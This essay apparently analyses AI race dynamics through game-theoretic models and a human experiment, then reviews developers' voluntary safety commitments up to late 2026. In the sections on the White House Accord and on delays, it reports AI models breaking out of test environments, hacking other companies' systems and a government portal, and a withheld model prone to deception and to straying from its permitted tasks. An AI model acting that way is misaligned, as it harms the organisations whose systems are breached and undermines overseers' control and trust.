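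In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. If one unit of time is ten years, these values mean that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that firms discount the future at 30% a year. Pacing is worth more than racing if the risk is above 5% a year, and racing stops being an equilibrium if it is above 10%. The next table applies the formulas to a risk that is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold, with values in years of current profit.

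| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What firms can sustain | Longest joint pause to let safety catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.0 | 4.2 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 4.0 | 3.8 | Either | 4.5 months |
| 9% | 4.0 | 3.4 | Either | 15 months |
| 12% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Pacing | 22 months |

At 4% both firms earn more by racing, so they have no shared upside from pacing. At 6% or 9% both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. An early norm could matter most in these cases, because it could lead each firm to expect restraint from the other. A firm can't easily create that expectation by slowing down alone. In one simulation, with an effective hazard of 9% a year, a small leader keeps to the threshold until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

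The last column contains the model's best argument for acting early. Under the pacing strategy, level firms race while they are below the threshold, match the threshold's speed once they reach it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are too far above it, they race, because they would give up too much growth by waiting and the danger would continue while they waited. At a risk of 6% a year, firms that have raced above the threshold for five months would have to wait another five months for safety to catch up, and would rather keep going. So firms that would have accepted a norm half a year earlier may reject it, even though the danger has not changed.

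When one firm is ahead, the follower always races to catch up. The leader may pause at once, extend its lead a little first, or never pause, depending on how big its lead is and how far it is above the safe level. If it pauses, it gives up its lead, and the two firms can then move forward together. The leader accepts this because its rival wants to avoid disaster, which makes lasting restraint possible once they are even.

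Firms can also enforce pacing with the same kind of threat as in the repeated game, that both will race forever if either goes faster than the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the risk is never high enough to make racing irrational, this threat works if and only if both firms prefer pacing to racing. Because the rival responds instantly, a firm gains no advantage from defecting, so it compares only mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the payoff table. Shared upside is therefore enough to sustain the norm once firms expect one another to follow it.

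### What secrecy changes

Real developers can't respond instantly, because they train and test models for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed models are visible to rivals, bring in profit or create risk. A firm can race in secret for the length of the delay. When its rival finds out and starts to race too, the firm keeps the lead it has built.

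In the example with constant risk, pacing fails at a risk of 4% a year even if the delay is very short. It survives a delay of up to about ten months at 6% and about six years at 9%, and at 12% it survives any delay. So a norm that firms only slightly prefer to a race needs much better monitoring than one that protects them from a large danger.

These findings seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which more information made the race more dangerous. The results probably differ because firms can do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they accept. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously, so a firm that speeds up gives its rival a reason to do the same. Openness about capabilities may therefore make a race worse if firms cannot respond to what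 they learn, but strengthen a norm if they can.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Placing an evaluator inside each company could shorten the delay between making progress and revealing it, without giving rivals the details of a new model. Firms might accept this more easily while they have little to hide.

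The firms in the model also agree on the size of the risk, while real developers disagree about it. If one firm estimates the risk at 4% a year and another at 9%, the first sees no gain from pacing and will race, even though it understands its rival perfectly. Better evidence about the danger could then help a norm more than any monitoring. The model has only two firms, and the threat of a renewed race is harder to believe in a larger group.

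### If a rival will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan models two players who are close to deploying a very powerful AI. The first to deploy gets most or all of its value, but both suffer equally if the system turns out to be misaligned. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following.

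Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe and, if safe, is worth 100 to whoever deploys it. Deploying it costs 10, and each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The player who deploys can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the one who waits can expect −200. Deploying is better by 70, and would still be better by 70 if each player lost 10,000 in a disaster. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy.

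The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If a player believes that its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, waiting has an expected loss of 300. The advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170, and grows further with the size of the feared disaster. A common danger may therefore encourage a race between firms that each consider themselves the most responsible.

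Whether Tan's argument applies depends on when the players choose. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players decide before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. This difference is a reason to agree on norms early, while each firm can still influence whether the others race, and to doubt that those norms will hold near the end of the race, when a firm may decide that its rival is certain to deploy.

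That certainty is an assumption Tan makes about the race, though, and it may be wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop in the middle of a race, and one firm's pause can change what the other does. A shared disaster has no influence on a firm only if the firm believes its own restraint can't make the disaster less likely.

Tan also finds that sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to rush. If the follower received 40% of the value instead of nothing, the system would have to be worth 62.5 instead of 12.5 before rushing was worthwhile. With equal shares, rushing would not be worthwhile for a prize of any size. Developers could in principle agree to share before they know who will win, for the same reason that four firms that don't know which of them will lead can agree to restrain the leader.

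### How much the prize adds to the pressure

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the incentive to race. In its model, three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research shortens this period but leaves less time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it finishes earlier.

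Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk in each month, for a company to accept the delay. If a common rule delayed all three companies equally, they would lose only a month's interest on their future profits, or 0.25%. They should therefore accept any month's delay that cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

A company that decides alone sets a higher hurdle:

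*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule. It has three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Part of the hurdle, per month |
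|---|---|
| Earlier profits are worth more | 0.25% |
| The company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds | 0.50% |
| An earlier finish improves its odds of winning the prize | 7.5% |

The value of *κ* sounds modest when expressed as a lead. A company one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. Yet the contest makes up most of the hurdle, and the consequences in the model are large:

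| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule allows at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan presents these figures as calculations about a scenario, which is what they are. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, then set *κ* to the value that makes this their best choice. Impatience and the uncounted danger explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3%, so the contest has to account for the rest. Nobody has measured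 how strong the contest is, and the 7.5% is how strong it would have to be for companies to race that fast.

The contest matters less if the danger is smaller. When Gan recalibrates the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe, the hurdle falls to 1.7% a month. The contest's share of the extra danger also depends on whether one removes it before or after making companies count all the danger they cause. In the 75% case, removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it second eliminates only 39%. The average is 65%, compared with 44% in the 25% case. The contest and companies' neglect of the danger reinforce each other, because a company that ignores most of the danger has less reason to resist the prize.

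In the model, no voluntary pledge to go slowly would last. At the pace of the common rule, another month of delay is worth just 0.25%, so any company would gain by speeding up. If one company kept to that pace anyway, its two rivals would cut the share of their computing used for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

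In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so it can't punish a rival for breaking a pledge. This is why Gan finds that a pledge fails, while Fudenberg and Koh find that one can succeed. Gan's hurdle is better read as the large temptation that monitoring and rivals' responses would have to overcome.

In the model, conditions can also turn against a norm after companies have agreed to it. If finishing early matters half as much as in the main scenario, companies devote 8% of their computing to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it matters twice as much, they devote the maximum of 95%, and the chance is 81%. The share also rises with the number of companies, from 11% with two to 50% with three and 95% with four or five. If each new company simply adds its own hazard, the danger still grows with the number of companies,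 although each may devote less to research.

In the model, competing companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published all their findings about capabilities, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they publish. A company that had just made a breakthrough would also find it hardest to keep an agreement to share everything.

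### A staged race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in such a race. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. The experimenters recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each, for an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

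The winner could still lose everything to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied each faced their own risk. Players also earned a small amount each round, and earned more for choosing unsafe development.

The payoffs given earlier come from this game. Two always-safe players expect 59 each and two always-unsafe players expect 68(1 − *r*) each, where *r* is the maximum risk, so mutual safety is worth more once *r* exceeds about 13%. An always-unsafe player who meets an always-safe one wins the whole prize and expects 121.6(1 − *r*), while the safe player gets 5.4.

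| Maximum risk | Each, if both are safe | Each, if both are unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With these two strategies, there is no shared upside at 10% risk. At 30%, which the experimenters didn't test, both players would gain from mutual safety, but each would do better by being unsafe, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual safety becomes stable only above about 51.5%. From there to about 92%, the race is a stag hunt, and above that, being safe is the better choice even against an unsafe rival. Mutual safety therefore starts to benefit both players at a much lower risk than the one at which it becomes stable.

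Always being safe is a poor strategy even at 90%, because a rival can exploit it with one small violation. Suppose the rival is unsafe in the first of nine rounds and safe afterwards. It finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback. It can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if it had always been safe. The best strategy at this level is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. An early norm of being careful whatever rivals do would be similarly easy to exploit.

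### How the players behaved

After the first round, participants chose unsafe development on average 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The difference between the 10% group and the others was statistically significant, but the experimenters added that group after seeing the earlier results. They had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no such difference. A separate test of willingness to take risks didn't predict participants' choices in the race.

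The rival's most recent choice was a better predictor. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later, though controlling for other factors weakened this link.

The evidence for the claim in the title is less consistent. In one analysis, players who were ahead after both had played safe were less likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was not statistically significant in another analysis that left out their first move. The experimenters looked for all these patterns after their original predictions failed, and they warn against treating them as causes. Still, the tendency to copy an unsafe rival is strong and fits other research on repeated games, so a norm can break down quickly after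 a single violation, even if most firms would have preferred to keep it.

The game is a less direct test of shared upside than it looks, because a setback hits only the player whose own unsafe choices led to it. A loser keeps whatever they have earned, so nobody suffers from a rival's accident. Players gain from mutual safety because they can split the same prize without each risking everything for it. The experiment therefore tests whether people can avoid a wasteful contest, but it can't show whether fear of a common disaster or of losing the public's trust would make them act more safely.

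Sharing the risk would not necessarily make players safer. Suppose one unsafe player is enough to cause a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings, and a second adds no further risk. Both would still gain from mutual safety when the risk is above 13%, so their shared upside would be the same. But a safe player who meets an unsafe one would now expect 5.4(1 − *r*) instead of 5.4, while two unsafe players would still expect 68(1 − *r*) each. A player facing an unsafe rival would then do better by being unsafe too, at any risk below 100%. At a risk of 90%, the trust threshold would rise from about 3% to 12%.

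Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. These figures are weak evidence of what the models would do in a real race. One smaller model they examined closely recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Renaming the choices without changing the game also changed how models played.

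### When an early norm would survive

An early agreement can decide which of two stable outcomes firms reach, but it can't make restraint stable when firms gain more by racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, an agreement could make a lasting difference if the yearly risk is between 5% and 10%. Below 5% firms gain nothing from restraint, and above 10% they have a reason to slow down even without an agreement, as long as they recognise the danger. A norm that firms adopt because they underestimate what a lead will be worth, or overestimate the danger, will probably fail when they learn more.

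Within that range, the norm is more secure if firms can see one another's internal progress and respond quickly. They should start by cooperating, react to clear violations and be willing to cooperate again afterwards. The players' habit of copying unsafe rivals suggests that resuming cooperation may be the hardest part, especially if a firm mistakes an honest error for a violation. A clear procedure for investigating suspected violations could prevent some of these mistakes.

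Several changes could break the norm even if nobody doubts the danger. A firm may build a large lead in secret. A new competitor that never agreed to the norm may enter. The prize may come to depend much more on finishing first, or capabilities may get so far ahead that no firm will wait for safety to catch up. If a firm becomes convinced that its rivals will deploy anyway, it may stop believing that its own caution makes any difference.

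The most useful early norms may therefore be those that let firms check on each other, such as giving outside evaluators access to models before release. These norms require less knowledge of future dangers than detailed safety standards, and they make later agreements easier to enforce. A firm gives up little by opening its laboratory while its rivals are level with it, but it would give up much more by first doing so after a breakthrough, when its rivals would most want to look.

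## What AI developers have agreed and whether they keep to it

By December 2026 the leading AI developers had made safety promises to two US presidents and to a summit in Seoul, and had helped King Charles draw up a set of principles. Nearly all of these norms are voluntary. How well a norm can hold depends on what a firm gives up to follow it, who can check that the firm complies, what happens if the firm doesn't, and whether the norm still applies when rivals break it.

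### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, as Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) reports, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test products internally and externally before release, to guard against hackers and disloyal staff, to label AI-generated content and to share information about risks. This required fairly little new work from large developers, since several were already doing much of it. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments, and none of the companies promised to hold back a model.

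The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 could require far greater sacrifices. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. A company that kept this promise at the wrong moment could fall behind its competitors. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has reached them, so outsiders can rarely show that it has broken its promise.

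### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded all 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments. Companies earned points on a detailed rubric, based on the eight commitments, for what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, and the average was about 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

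The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that hold everything a model has learned, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The low scores probably reflect poor disclosure more than poor security. Weights are among a company's most valuable assets, so it has a strong reason to protect them whatever it has promised, but much less reason to tell the public how. Disclosure still matters for trust between firms, because without it rivals can't tell which companies are protecting their weights.

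The forum members' lead is hard to interpret. Membership may have made them more careful, but the forum also admits only companies that already publish guidelines and review their models. Apple joined the commitments a year after most of the others and was not selling comparable models, so its 13% doesn't necessarily mean it broke promises.

The researchers also found the commitments so vague that it was often unclear what a company had to do to satisfy them. More than two years later, the researchers couldn't tell from public information what many of the companies had done. The White House had never set up a way to monitor compliance.

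*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve of the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate or named a level of capability at which they would pause development, although the Seoul commitments are built around such thresholds. The scores may be low partly because a young industry was held to the standards of older ones. But a company that adopted every good practice in its rivals' frameworks would have scored 52%, so the low scores also reflect a failure to adopt known practices.

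The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct more broadly. In December 2025 its panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+. No company earned better than a D for its plans to control AI that might surpass human abilities. Like the White House scores, these grades depend on judgement and on what companies choose to reveal. None of the three assessments could detect whether a company had quietly shortened a test it had promised to run.

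### Permission to follow a careless rival

Some frameworks let a firm relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay stronger than the competitor's.

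The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework were less specific, warning that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, a footnote had extended this exception to cases where any developer was about to reach dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards, putting the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

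The reasoning behind these clauses works best for misuse. In the earlier example with three developers, an attacker would succeed with probability 0.6 using C's model and 0.1 using A's. A could let its figure rise to 0.5 without making an attack more likely, because the attacker would still choose C. If the extra safeguards annoy customers, A loses sales without reducing the chance of an attack.

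The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because one company's accidents add to another's. The threshold for a meaningful increase in risk also matters. If companies ignore any release that raises the overall risk by a tenth or less, eight such releases in a row could more than double the risk without any company breaking its own rule.

A clause like this reduces a firm's exposure, which makes the rest of the framework easier to accept. It can also help sustain a norm, because a firm tempted to defect knows that others may follow and erase its advantage. But that threat deters only a firm that cares whether the others stay careful. A developer that never accepted the norm, or one that gives its models away, may not care, and its release could excuse every careful company from its commitments at once.

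The clauses also suggest how developers see their own situation. A firm in a one-off prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting whatever its rivals do, so it would gain little from permission to defect only after they had. A firm with enough private reason to keep its safeguards would not want to drop them. The clauses make most sense for a firm in a stag hunt, which prefers to be careful if the others are but doesn't trust them to be. Lawyers may simply have wanted room to change course later.

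### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until 2026 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included an unusually strict promise to pause if a new model became too capable for the company's existing safeguards, and to stay paused until it had better ones. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, apart from exceptions for cases where other developers were reckless. In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to apply stronger protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because the company couldn't rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons.

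In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

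Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the rules were harder to apply than the company had expected. Governments had done little to bind its competitors. Some safeguards the old policy would eventually have required, such as protecting model weights against the best-equipped states, were probably beyond any single company. And if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do research on the most capable models.

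This is the 2019 paper's argument about exposure, made by a company that considered itself exposed. In Gan's model, one careful company among three still made a catastrophe less likely, which gives some reason to think a lone pause can achieve something. But the model leaves out a leading company's influence over its rivals and governments, and Anthropic's case depends heavily on that influence.

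Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because it meant that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Painter also warned that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The criticism was much harsher by November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitment, and more than 1,000 people signed.

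A promise that a company no longer intends to keep gives its rivals no assurance, so replacing Anthropic's old promise may have been the honest choice. But unless a reckless rival triggered one of the old promise's exceptions, outsiders could rely on it without knowing what Anthropic's leaders thought about the race. Under the new policy, a rival has to guess whether Anthropic considers itself ahead. Two companies could each promise to slow down when leading, each believe the other was in front, and both continue at full speed.

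### The White House Accord

The US government began to take a larger role in 2026, mostly through more voluntary arrangements. In May it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August it presented leading developers with a framework for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only the companies that might take part would know the details. A government examiner can look at an unreleased model without exposing it to rivals. But if the rules are secret, neither the public nor other developers can tell whether a participant has followed them.

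On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of controls in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. First, a company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers.

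The passage about hacking clearly came from disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

Companies of this size can afford these measures, and they had already taken or promised some of them, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (CP24, 2026). The audits could still be valuable, because outsiders had previously relied largely on what a company chose to publish. But the auditors assess whether a company's controls are working, and a weak control can work as intended. Chemical companies' auditors certified management systems in much the same way, with no measurable effect on emissions.

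Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The accord leaves open whether the four steps will become law, and the signatories accepted them either way.

None of the four layers depends on what competitors do, so the accord is firmer on paper than a framework that lets a company change its commitments if rivals are careless. But it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and no Chinese developer signed. It does include xAI, which isn't a Forum member. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could matter more than the four layers, because each company could regularly ask what the others were doing.

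On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). This report is more direct evidence of conduct than any scorecard. OpenAI had the highest score on the 2023 commitments, and its staff had apparently seen the danger. The accord's board committee could help in a case like this if the warnings reached it and the directors were willing to delay a product in response.

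Outside pressure explains most of the accord. The White House called the meeting to address public fears, after months of incidents and growing opposition to data centres. Duball also mentions a class-action lawsuit over OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The six companies also had a common interest in the accord, because it gave them a visible response to the alarm without adding legal duties. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the accord satisfied the public without changing how companies test their models, it would protect them all from a backlash but not reduce the danger.

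### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan to create a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

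FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from the law, which requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

The three AI companies plan to start without that support. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough backing inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A Chinese account of the same reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves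 before it got more involved. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord a few days after this report, presumably because it asked much less of their companies.

According to 李, the Authority would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also spell out what a company must do to keep promises it has already made, which would address the vagueness that made the 2023 commitments hard to check. The working group hadn't settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted the Center had the resources to keep up.

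The companies were considering several people as scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but had not yet approached everyone on their lists. Someone from a group that already tests frontier models would know where to look for problems. Any adviser on the board of a member company's parent foundation would need to stay out of decisions about that company.

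At the end of September the plan had no published rules on membership or enforcement, and the companies hoped to launch by early 2027. They didn't expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open models, although any model above a certain capability level might have to meet the standards later. The first evaluations would then leave out some of the developers most likely to give an attacker an easier target. Some critics fear instead that the founders could write standards that keep smaller rivals out.

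Without a law behind it, the Authority could punish a member by publishing a bad result or withdrawing a certificate. The harm to the member would depend on whether customers, insurers or governments insisted on the certificate. The accord could indirectly create some of this pressure, since its signatories need outside auditors and the Authority plans to say which auditors are qualified. Similarly, the US government required offshore oil operators to use auditors accredited by an industry body. A rule like that for AI would extend the Authority's influence to companies that never joined it.

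This arrangement offers better evidence than any other from autumn 2026 that some developers see a common interest in safety. The three companies are close competitors, they first asked for an arrangement with government oversight, and they continued when that failed. But they also had reason to fear stricter laws, and the White House had told them to reach agreement. A former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work cautioned that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations in response to public worry. The Authority will first be seriously tested when a member's most profitable model fails an evaluation.

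### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders, including Hassabis and Huang, to Dumfries House in Scotland. After confidential discussions, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts such talks, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, a list of ten (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for a fair division of its benefits, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions (The Straits Times, 2026, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*).

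Participants in the Dumfries House Principles on AI came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. But the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement, as Faisal notes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) gives "prudence at the frontier" as one theme. It would be difficult to show that a company had failed to meet such a general standard or, without a list of signatories, that it had agreed to it.

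The foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge the principles as a failed attempt at one. Their main use may be to give critics words to hold companies to. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, responded that AI companies must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress". This closely resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms move forward only as fast as safety allows. Firms in the model follow that strategy because each can see when the other speeds up, but the principles give companies no way to see this.

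| Norm | Main cost to a firm | Who can check | Penalty | If rivals defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Testing and security | Anyone, using what firms disclose | None | No provision |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Possibly a whole model | Mostly the firm itself | None | Some frameworks allow weaker safeguards |
| US testing framework (August 2026) | Early access for examiners | The government | Not public | Not public |
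| White House Accord | Audits and internal staff | Outside auditors and the board | None announced | Still applies |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Tests and incident reports | Accredited auditors, perhaps the Authority | Undecided | Undecided |
| Dumfries House Principles | Almost nothing | Nobody | None | No provision |

Apart from the Seoul commitments, the firm duties in the table are ones where compliance demands little of developers. Some of the companies that made the Seoul commitments have since written exceptions or withdrawn the part that could have stopped them. Developers are sometimes willing to make sacrifices for safety, since two did so in the same autumn although no agreement required it.

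### Delays that cost something

OpenAI shelved its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more prone to deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It lost the money it had spent preparing the October release and perhaps several weeks of sales, at a time when a small lead could disappear in a few months.

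Private interest and outside pressure are enough to explain OpenAI's decision to wait, without any appeal to common interest. The company was already facing a lawsuit and questions from governments because its agents had broken into other companies' systems and the Australian Medicare portal. Another model that strayed from its instructions would have been a poor product and a legal risk, whatever Google or Anthropic released that month. The decision does show that OpenAI's safety tests could stop a finished model. There had been good reason to doubt this, because its executives had reportedly dismissed warnings months earlier.

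Basu reports that Altman also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may reduce the pressure to release models early, but OpenAI gave up less than it seems, because it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to private interest. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would wait until January, at least six weeks, before pretraining its next model, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had forced the decision and that no rival had agreed to do the same. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

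The difference between six weeks and three days is a good measure of how much one company can do alone. Anthropic bears the whole delay, but its rivals keep training and it continues its own smaller-scale research. If every leading developer had waited, the postponement would presumably have been much closer to six weeks. In Gan's model, a six-week setback is worthwhile for a company acting alone only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by more than 11 percentage points, or by more than 2 if the overall danger is much smaller. Two or three extra days are very unlikely to do that.

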